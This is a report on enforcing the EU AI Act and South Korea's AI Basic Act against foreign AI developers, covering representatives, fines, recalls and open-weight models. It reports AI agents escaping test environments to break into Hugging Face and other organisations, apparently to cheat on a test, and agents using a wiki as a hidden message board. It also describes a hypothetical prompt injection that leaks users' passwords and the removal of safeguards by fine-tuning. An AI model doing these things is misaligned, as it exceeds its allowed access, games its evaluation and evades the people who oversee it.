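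Pistillo also considers it unclear how courts will interpret the Act's reference to a provider's own use "in the Union". Use by the provider's staff in a European office would be the obvious case. The Act might also apply if a system runs in California but employees in Europe use its output. If a company has no European staff and uses its model only in its home country, that use has much less connection to the EU. Pistillo's interpretation would therefore mainly help regulators with companies they can already reach through a European office.

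For a company that already sells models in Europe, the dispute over whether the Act covers internal models mostly affects what its representative has to keep and check. OpenAI, for example, already has to comply for its public models. If the Act also covers an internal model, OpenAI must document that model too, and a representative would have to keep a copy of the documentation. If the Act does not cover internal use, a developer that never releases anything could avoid appointing a representative.

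### Which developers have appointed a representative

No public record seems to name a representative under the AI Act for DeepSeek or any other foreign AI developer. Developers may have appointed representatives without disclosing them, since Article 54 does not require a provider to publish its representative's name. The representative only has to give the AI Office a copy of its mandate on request.

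The GDPR is more transparent in this respect, since companies must name their representative in their privacy policies. DeepSeek appointed Prighter as its GDPR representative in May 2025, but this does not by itself satisfy Article 54 of the AI Act, which requires a mandate for different tasks. Some developers may also believe the open-source exemption covers them, or may still have time to appoint a representative because their models are older.

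A public list would cost very little. European companies that build on foreign models could use it to check whether a developer had a representative before relying on its model, much as importers will have to do for high-risk systems.

### South Korea's domestic agents

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to activities abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users. While the EU's rule has no minimum company size, the Korean one mostly applies to larger businesses. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a foreign AI company with no address or place of business in South Korea must appoint a domestic agent if it meets any one of these conditions:

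- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won;
- its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won;
- its AI products or services had an average of more than one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the previous year;
- the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, has fined it for disobeying a corrective order.

The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, converts the revenue thresholds to about $662 million and $6.6 million.

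IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticizes the thresholds for sparing all but the largest technology companies. That is true of the first threshold, but a fairly small AI company can meet the one set at $6.6 million in annual revenue. The thresholds are more likely to miss a free chatbot that becomes popular quickly. DeepSeek launched its chatbot in South Korea in January 2025. If the Act had been in force then, the user threshold would not have applied to DeepSeek until January 2026, because it is based on user numbers from the last months of the previous year. South Korea's privacy regulator had finished its main investigation of the chatbot by April 2025.

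The condition about fines could extend the duty to appoint an agent to smaller companies, but only after they have disobeyed the ministry. A company that has ignored an order and a fine may well ignore that duty too.

### What the agent does and who answers for it

The company must appoint the agent in writing and report the appointment to the ministry, according to *TMT 2025* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The agent submits the results of safety measures for the largest models and asks the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as "high-impact", meaning that it may seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, as in recruitment or loan screening. The agent also helps the company carry out the safety measures required for high-impact systems.

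Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the agent as responsible for answering government inquiries, but the Korean law firms Shin & Kim and Lee & Ko list only specific tasks. If the Korean firms are right, the ministry may not be able to rely on the agent to answer every question, such as why a chatbot failed to label its output.

The safety results may be the most useful information the agent provides. They must cover how the company identified, assessed and reduced the model's risks, and how it manages risk in general. But this duty applies only to models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The models must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have a broad and significant effect on people's fundamental rights. A foreign company could dispute that its model meets any of these conditions, and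 the ministry may have trouble checking how much computing power the company used.

South Korea treats an agent's violation of the law as the foreign company's own, so the company cannot escape responsibility by blaming an agent who submitted a false report or none at all. This closes the gap in the EU's rules on false information, at least on paper. But it doesn't give the ministry anyone in the country to collect money from, because the company responsible for the agent's breach is still abroad.

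South Korea's 2025 privacy rule requires a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary as its local agent. The company cannot hire a small outside firm to deal with the privacy regulator and keep the subsidiary, with its staff and money in Seoul, out of the case. The AI Basic Act has thresholds similar to the privacy law's, according to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*, but it requires an agent only from companies with no address or place of business in the country.

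It is unclear how this applies to a company such as Google, which has a Korean subsidiary. When the ministry presented its plans in September 2025, Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that both companies would need an agent. That would make sense if the ministry does not count a subsidiary, which is legally a separate company, as its parent's place of business. The privacy rule avoids this uncertainty by specifying whom the parent must appoint.

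### Small fines and a grace period

South Korea can fine a company up to 30 million won, or about $21,000, for failing to appoint a local agent. For a company that only just meets the total revenue threshold, this is 0.003% of its annual revenue, compared with a possible 3% under the EU AI Act. Paying the fine might be cheaper than hiring an agent. The maximum fine is the same for disobeying a corrective order. A company that breaches the rules on high-impact systems is fined only if it then ignores such an order, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026).

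The ministry can put more pressure on a company by ordering it to suspend a service that threatens safety, according to Cooley. A suspension would cost the provider of a popular chatbot far more than $21,000. But a company abroad could ignore the order, and the fine for disobeying is too small to persuade a large developer to comply.

The ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year, which therefore runs until at least January 2027. During this period, it generally will not open investigations or impose fines, except in cases that cause serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. No foreign company appears to have been fined for failing to appoint an agent.

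## The European AI Office's powers over foreign model providers

The EU's grace period for providers of general-purpose models ended on 2 August 2026. Since then the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to demand information from these providers, evaluate their models, request changes or a recall, and impose fines. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most AI systems.

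Every provider must publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, and most must keep technical documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

### Informal talks

The AI Office's "first tool of choice" is technical compliance dialogues, in which a provider explains how it assesses and reduces risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Office may use its formal powers if these dialogues are not sufficient.

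A provider that declines to talk to the AI Office breaks no rule, and before August 2026 it risked little by doing so. In March an official there complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

The Commission also rewards companies that sign its voluntary code of practice, which sets out how to comply with the Act. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other providers to expect more requests for information. Most leading Western developers have signed, but Meta has not. The prospect of more requests matters less to a company that does not intend to answer them.

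### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must explain its purpose and set a deadline. The provider or its authorised representative must answer, and the provider remains responsible if its lawyers send a misleading reply.

Article 91 applies to providers, which the Act defines to include companies outside the EU. The Act therefore avoids the problem that Britain's Serious Fraud Office had with KBR, where the statute did not clearly extend to documents held by a foreign company. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that refusing a request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own", even if the model itself breaks no rule.

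A provider that ignores the Commission's first request for documents will probably receive another before it faces a fine. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, describes this sequence. If the provider ignores the second request too, the Commission can fine it but still does not have the documents. An authorised representative might hold a copy of the technical documentation, but a provider that ignores the Commission may never have appointed one.

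### The first requests

The Commission sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded Prighter, which represents DeepSeek under the GDPR and, he writes, also represents providers of general-purpose models. He was therefore well placed to see the requests, but his firm benefits if companies think they need help answering them.

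Other reports give later dates because they describe announcements. Virkkunen told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which fits Mätzler's date. She wrote about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, and the Commission made a statement on 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

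The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked developers how they comply with EU copyright law if they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

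AFP put the total at more than 30 companies, but Euractiv reported that more than 30 received the copyright questions alone. If Euractiv is right, far fewer developers may have had to answer questions about safety.

The Commission has not named the companies that received its information requests, but a spokesman said they were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

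There is no public confirmation that DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer received a request, though some may well have, since China has several of Asia's leading AI companies. Prighter's work for DeepSeek does not show whether DeepSeek received one, because Prighter has other clients and a GDPR appointment does not cover the AI Act.

The Commission does not seem to have published how many of the recipients had no office in the EU, or how many of those replied. Nor does it seem to have fined anyone for failing to answer.

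### Evaluating a model

If the information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The office must first consult the board of national representatives and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can request access through an API, which lets the testers' software query the model directly, or through other technical means, including the source code.

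If a provider refuses access, it risks a fine, and the AI Office can still test whatever the public can use. It could test DeepSeek's chatbot from Brussels without DeepSeek's permission, for example. But it could not test unreleased versions or switch off the safeguards to find out what the model can do without them. Articles 91 to 93 also give no power to enter a provider's premises or interview its staff, although the Commission can do both under the Digital Services Act.

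Even a company with European customers may be slow to provide access. Anthropic agreed to share its Mythos model with the EU only in June, after months of requests, according to The Next Web. It had earlier declined to meet members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because of the short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesman said the AI Office would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

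That prospect may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the political pressure on the company at the time. Cornelißen writes that by 10 September ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A provider's own government can also obstruct enforcement. In 2026 the United States used export controls against a Mythos-based model because of its hacking abilities (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). If such controls covered access by foreign officials, an American developer might have to choose between breaking American law and refusing a European evaluation. If it refused, it could argue that it should not be fined, because Article 101 requires the Commission to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

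### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with such a request, which makes it closer to an order than an ordinary request is.

The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as Italy's consumer authority did with DeepSeek. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, other providers will conclude that the office wants to avoid confrontation.

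On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. This somewhat overstates the power, because Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider take these steps but gives it no means of taking them itself. OpenAI could withdraw a model from the EU by turning off European access to its servers. If a provider in China refused to do the same, its model would stay online while the Commission prepared a fine. A model with public weights would remain in use even if the provider obeyed.

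### Can the Commission order others to block a model?

Articles 91 to 93 apply only to model providers, so the Commission cannot use them to order an internet provider, cloud company or app store to cut off a general-purpose model. The Digital Services Act lets a court block a service, but only under strict conditions and only if that Act covers the service.

The AI Act offers another possible route for AI systems, the products that companies build from models. Article 74 extends the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which covers products such as toys and electrical goods, to AI systems. Article 14 of that regulation requires member states to give their market surveillance authorities powers over websites and apps that sell or provide dangerous products. An authority can require someone to remove the relevant content or display a warning. If nobody complies, it can require online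 service companies to restrict access to the website or app.

Under Article 75 of the Act, the AI Office has the same powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. DeepSeek's chatbot is such a system, so the office could argue that it may have internet providers block the chatbot, even though it has no such power over the underlying model.

Even on this argument, the office could block DeepSeek's chatbot only if it posed a serious risk that no other effective means could remove. An ignored letter or an unpaid fine would not be enough. Blocking the chatbot would also leave the model available in other companies' products. The regulation was written with websites that sell physical goods in mind, so a court might want clearer legal authority before it let the office block a chatbot used by millions of people. No authority appears to have tried this against an AI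 service.

National authorities are unlikely to be the first to try. According to Marcelin, only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of contact points for the Act by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

### How large a fine can be

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies whether the provider breaks the substantive rules, ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers, denies access to its model or refuses a requested measure.

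The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with an annual turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger companies. A company with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined up to nine months' turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Google's parent, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion.

The maximum fine is therefore largest relative to turnover for small companies. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate, so a start-up is unlikely to receive the maximum. Small foreign developers are also the providers most likely to have no assets in the EU.

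Unlike the Digital Services Act, Article 101 does not provide for a penalty that grows with each day of delay. The Commission can consider how long a provider has ignored a request when it sets the fine, but the fine under that decision does not increase if the provider continues to ignore the request.

### Collecting the fine

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The provider can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. A challenge does not automatically suspend payment, though the Commission often accepts a bank guarantee while a case is pending.

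If the provider does not pay, the Commission can rely on Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which makes a Commission decision imposing a payment on a company enforceable in every member state, much like a final court judgment. If the company has a bank account in Ireland, for example, the Commission takes its decision to the authority that Ireland has designated, which checks only that the document is authentic and attaches an enforcement order. The Commission can then have the money seized under Irish civil procedure. Irish courts can hear complaints that the seizure was irregular, but only the EU's Court of Justice can suspend enforcement.

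Under the procedure, the Commission does not need a second trial over whether the provider broke the law. The Dutch privacy regulator has no comparable way to enforce its fine against Clearview AI in every member state.

Article 299 binds only EU countries, so a court in California or Beijing does not have to attach an enforcement order to the decision. An American court would probably treat the decision as a foreign penalty and refuse to enforce it.

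The Commission therefore has to find something the provider owns in the EU. This could be a bank account, shares in a European subsidiary, or money that European customers owe for using the model. If national law allows the Commission to intercept those payments, it may be able to collect from a developer that has no EU office but sells access to businesses in Germany and France. There may be nothing to seize if the developer offers a free chatbot and keeps its money in China.

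### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic sell to European customers and have answered the Commission's questions, so their cases test what the AI Office can learn from providers that cooperate.

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, apparently to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

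The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July (Foo, Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU of the incident under the Act.

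It is also unclear whether OpenAI reported another incident on time. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but Regnier would not say when. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control.

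Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the German news agency dpa-AFX, had reported the demand by 9 October.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

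On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No formal investigation appears to have opened by 6 December.

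### Does the Act cover escapes during testing?

The companies may have a good defence because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the cases raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), the New York Times also considered the Hugging Face break-in a murky area for enforcement.

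The Commission's Virkkunen has called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

This theory is most convincing for a model already on the market, because its provider must keep assessing and reducing its risks after release. Stan identifies one of the models in the Hugging Face incident as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI had already released Sol in Europe, further tests of it would not have counted as pre-release testing. But the exemption fits much better for the internal research model that, by OpenAI's account, played the largest confirmed part in the incident.

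The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission might also argue that this exclusion applies because the agents attacked real organisations. However, the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI meant to keep its test isolated, so an accidental escape does not fit the definition well.

An agent that breaks into a company during a test does the same damage as one that does so after release, which is a practical reason to read the exemption narrowly. But lawmakers chose to exempt testing, and a court may conclude that only they can narrow the exemption.

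Both companies replied to the Commission's questions despite the dispute. A less cooperative provider could refuse the initial request for information, arguing that Article 91 covers only information needed to check compliance with the Act and that the Act does not apply to its tests. The Commission could fine the provider, but if the provider appealed, the EU's courts would have to decide whether the Act covers such tests.

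### What cooperation does not solve

OpenAI and Anthropic hold most of the evidence about their own incidents. A victim such as Hugging Face can describe an attack it has noticed, but only the developer has the full records of what its agents did during a test. If its monitoring missed an incident, the developer could answer the Commission honestly and still report too few.

The Commission has the same problem with many of the Act's other duties. In an open letter described in Uuk's November newsletter, three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers noted that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as how much computing power a company used or how its models performed in evaluations.

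The AI Office needs more than access to a model to check a provider's answers. An evaluator can repeat a test and compare the results, but cannot tell from the model alone how staff responded to a warning. The Office can also compare the answers with the provider's incident reports and with information from victims and employees. It has opened a whistleblower tool, which could be especially valuable with foreign providers because employees abroad can send information without the Commission having to send anyone to them.

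### Staff and pace

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Other counts put the safety team at between 36 and just over 40. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. According to Christoph, the research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

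Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen defended the office's expertise by telling a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office can also draw on the scientific panel and specialised safety firms, and has invited experts to a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

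Critics also think the office has moved too slowly. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, complained in July that Europe had met the first autonomous break-in with "silence". Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said in the autumn that enforcement was not at the level he would like. Regnier answered that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore".

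The July complaint was somewhat unfair, because the Commission could not compel anyone to answer until 2 August. It sent its first requests three weeks later. The delay since then is harder to defend, but a hurried case might fail on appeal, especially if it depends on an untested reading of the research exemption.

Observers also disagree about where such a small office should direct its effort. Chloé Touzet of the safety organisation SaferAI wants it to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and expects the first three to six months to influence how it operates for years. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns against basing priorities on headlines about hacking and loss of control, because the Act also protects fundamental rights.

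Touzet's approach makes sense if the aim is to prevent the gravest harm with about 35 enforcement staff. But those staff would spend most of their time on companies that already answer letters, and would have little left for smaller foreign developers that do not.

Possible American retaliation is another reason for caution. After the Commission decided in July to fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened tariffs. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American business. The Commission therefore has to consider the effect of tariffs on European exporters that have nothing to do with AI.

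The Commission took two years to fine X after opening proceedings. If it opened cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 and worked at the same speed, it would reach a decision around the end of 2028.

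## Open-weight models: who can be ordered to do what

In November 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI put the weights, or trained parameters, of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face. Anyone can download them and run the model without contacting Moonshot. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot could not recall copies already downloaded, so a regulator would also have to turn to others.

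### What the developer no longer controls

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can switch it off, leaving customers with no copy to use. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, American officials ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using that model and the less widely available Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by deactivating both for all users, according to Gizmodo's *Cybersecurity Experts Are Baffled by Trump’s Ban of Anthropic’s New AI Models* (2026).

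Moonshot could do the same with Kimi's own app, but it has no connection to the copies people have downloaded, so it cannot switch them off or install a repair. It can publish repaired weights, but each user has to decide to download them.

Moonshot also cannot tell how many copies exist. Hugging Face counts downloads, but people can copy a downloaded file, alter it and publish the result under another name. Christakis reports that a search for DeepSeek's R1 on the site returned more than 1,000 derivative models. Untracked copies make the duty to report serious incidents harder to fulfil, because a developer learns of an accident on someone else's computer only if somebody tells it.

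### Who counts as the provider

The European Commission can use its powers over general-purpose models only against a model's provider. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), when a developer uploads its model to a website, the developer is the provider, not the website. Moonshot is therefore the provider of K3.1 Pro. The Commission knows which company to address, but it may have as much trouble enforcing a fine against Moonshot as against any other company in China.

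If a developer clearly rules out use of its model in the EU, including in products for the EU market, a company that sells a product containing the model there becomes the model's provider instead. But the guidelines describe a developer that supplies its model outside the EU. They do not explain whether a licence term excluding the EU is enough when people there can also open the download page.

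If the substitute provider is a German software company, the Commission can deal with a company that has an address and assets in the EU but does not know how the developer trained the model. The company could remove the model from its own product, but it has no more control than the Commission over copies elsewhere. The rule may work mainly by discouraging European companies from building on models whose developers have excluded the EU.

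Sometimes there is no developer to pursue, because the company has dissolved or someone uploaded the model under a pseudonym. The guidelines do not name a substitute provider for these cases. A company does not become the provider of an abandoned model just by selling a product built on it. If the developer had an authorised representative, the representative should still hold the technical documentation, but many open-source developers are not required to appoint one.

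Even well-known companies may disagree about who is responsible for a model. Runway created Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released in 2022, and Stability AI paid for the computing power. When researchers asked about the model's misuse in 2024, Stability AI said it had not released or maintained that version, and Runway did not reply, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

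### The open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties, partly to encourage research and partly because publishing a model already reveals a lot about it. Providers lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. The table follows the guidelines and the text of Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
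|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

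For a foreign open-source model without systemic risk, the Commission may have no one in the EU to write to and no technical file to request.

To qualify, a model needs published weights and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it free of charge. The licence can require users to credit the developer and can include proportionate safety restrictions, but it cannot require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses.

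Kimi K3, the model that K3.1 Pro builds on, has such a licence. Willison (2026) quotes the clause in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A company that sells access to models, and whose group earns more than $20 million in any twelve months, must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison notes that Moonshot consistently calls the model "open weight" and never claims it is open source. K3.1 Pro has its own custom licence, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. If that licence keeps the clause, Moonshot has all the duties of an ordinary provider, including appointing an authorised representative.

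A licence that excludes Europeans would fail the test too, because it does not let everyone use the model. A German company that becomes the provider in the developer's place probably could not claim the exemption either.

K3.1 Pro may pose systemic risk in any case. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. With 104 billion active parameters, K3.1 Pro would cross the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations at about 16 trillion tokens, which is not unusual for a large model today. Moonshot could dispute the classification, but not by citing its safety measures, because the guidelines treat these as ways to manage a systemic risk and not as proof that the risk is absent.

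The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *DeepSeek*, a 2025 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, put R1 well below 10^25 operations. CSIS thought the Commission might still designate it on other grounds, such as its size or number of business users. CSIS also doubted that R1 was open source under the Act, because DeepSeek's privacy policy let the company use personal data for many purposes. That objection applies more to the chatbot than to the downloadable weights, which people can run without giving DeepSeek any data. The test in the later guidelines is whether people have to provide personal data to get or use the model itself.

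### When someone changes the model

Anyone who has the weights can train the model further (fine-tuning). Under the Commission's guidelines, they become the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects what it can do or how much risk it poses. The Commission's indicative test is whether the extra training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

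Moonshot might not disclose that figure. If a fine-tuner cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. A new provider has to document only its own changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the changed model and reduce its risks.

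The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this limit. A high limit spares the many small companies that adapt models for their own customers. But computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is, because someone can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to build it. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards built into a model, which leaves only controls outside it, such as a cloud company's.

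Under the one-third test, a person who removes K3.1 Pro's safeguards and publishes the result would not become a provider. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that the increase in risk is enough to make that person a provider. The person could reply that the guidelines gave them no reason to expect this.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains the open-source exemption on the ground that developers give up control of the models they release. Once a model is "in the wild", he writes, the burden shifts to whoever takes and deploys it. This works reasonably well when a company sells a medical product built on an open model, because the company has duties of its own, but badly when someone removes the safeguards and uploads the result, because the Act gives that person hardly any duties.

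### A recall of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Suppose that in 2027 testers discover a serious flaw in K3.1 Pro. When the model browses the web as a user's agent, a hidden instruction on a page can make it send the user's passwords to a stranger. The Commission evaluates the model, finds a serious systemic risk and asks Moonshot to recall it under Article 93 of the AI Act.

Moonshot could fix the model in its own app, delete the download page, publish repaired weights and warn users. If it did nothing, the Commission could fine it. Whether or not Moonshot cooperated, every copy people had downloaded since November 2026 would still have the flaw.

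#### The hosting site

Hugging Face could delete the page even if Moonshot refused. But the Commission cannot use Article 93 to force Hugging Face to delete it, because Hugging Face is not the provider. A regulator could instead send a notice under the Digital Services Act, as Berlin's data protection authority did to Apple and Google over DeepSeek's app. Hugging Face would then have to judge whether a flawed model counts as illegal content, and the answer is far from obvious.

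The site has been cautious about such requests. When it received a takedown request for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a dispute over who owned the rights, its staff responded in the discussion *Report : Legal issue(s)* by marking the page as disputed and waiting for a formal legal request, while reserving the right to disable the page.

The same model later disappeared from the site for another reason. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that a database used to train popular image generators contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images. People had also been using the model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, to make new ones. It was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face in August 2024, with more than 6 million downloads in a month. Runway removed it at the end of August, calling this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child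 abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down itself.

Runway removed the original *SD v1.5* from Hugging Face, but by 7 September another account had put a copy on the site. Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads of the model in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November, counting only recent downloads. Downloads from the site had dropped by more than half since the removal, but much of that may be due to the model's age. The model also stayed on a rival site, Civitai, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

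A host can find exact copies automatically by comparing file hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. This would catch one file in Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* archive that is identical to Runway's original, but not the smaller version next to it, which stores the same numbers less precisely and so has a different hash.

The case does not show what a determined host could achieve, because no regulator appears to have ordered the removal and Hugging Face left the copies online. Even if one site acts, users can move to another. In 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. It gave uploaders a short period before removing the models, and users organised to save the files. More than 5,000 of the models ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.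 The payment companies got Civitai to change its policy, but most of the benefit was lost when the models moved. A regulator that announced a recall of K3.1 Pro in advance would give people the same chance to make copies.

K3.1 Pro would be harder to share than an image generator. It has the same number of parameters as Kimi K3, whose weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Casual users are unlikely to store a spare copy, but a company or university easily could.

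#### Cloud companies

Kimi K3's size makes cloud companies more important. Analysts expect few users to run the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on their own machines because of the cost, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants*. Most businesses will instead pay a cloud company to run it for them. When the weights came out in July 2026, seven companies were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, as Willison noted.

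If the large cloud companies dropped K3.1 Pro, many of its business users would lose access within hours. The AI Act does not let the Commission order them to do this, but the companies would have good reason to act on a credible warning, because their own customers' passwords would be at risk. They would have less reason to drop a model whose flaw mainly hurt other people.

Moonshot's licence for K3 may give governments more leverage over cloud companies. Before K3, a company could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, almost any cloud company selling K3 now needs a contract with Moonshot, which probably gives Moonshot a share of the revenue. Peter Harrell, a former American official, has argued that US courts might treat a free download as an exchange of information that the government cannot easily prohibit.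 A contract is much easier to restrict, because the government could block it as a transaction with a foreign adversary or put Moonshot on a sanctions list.

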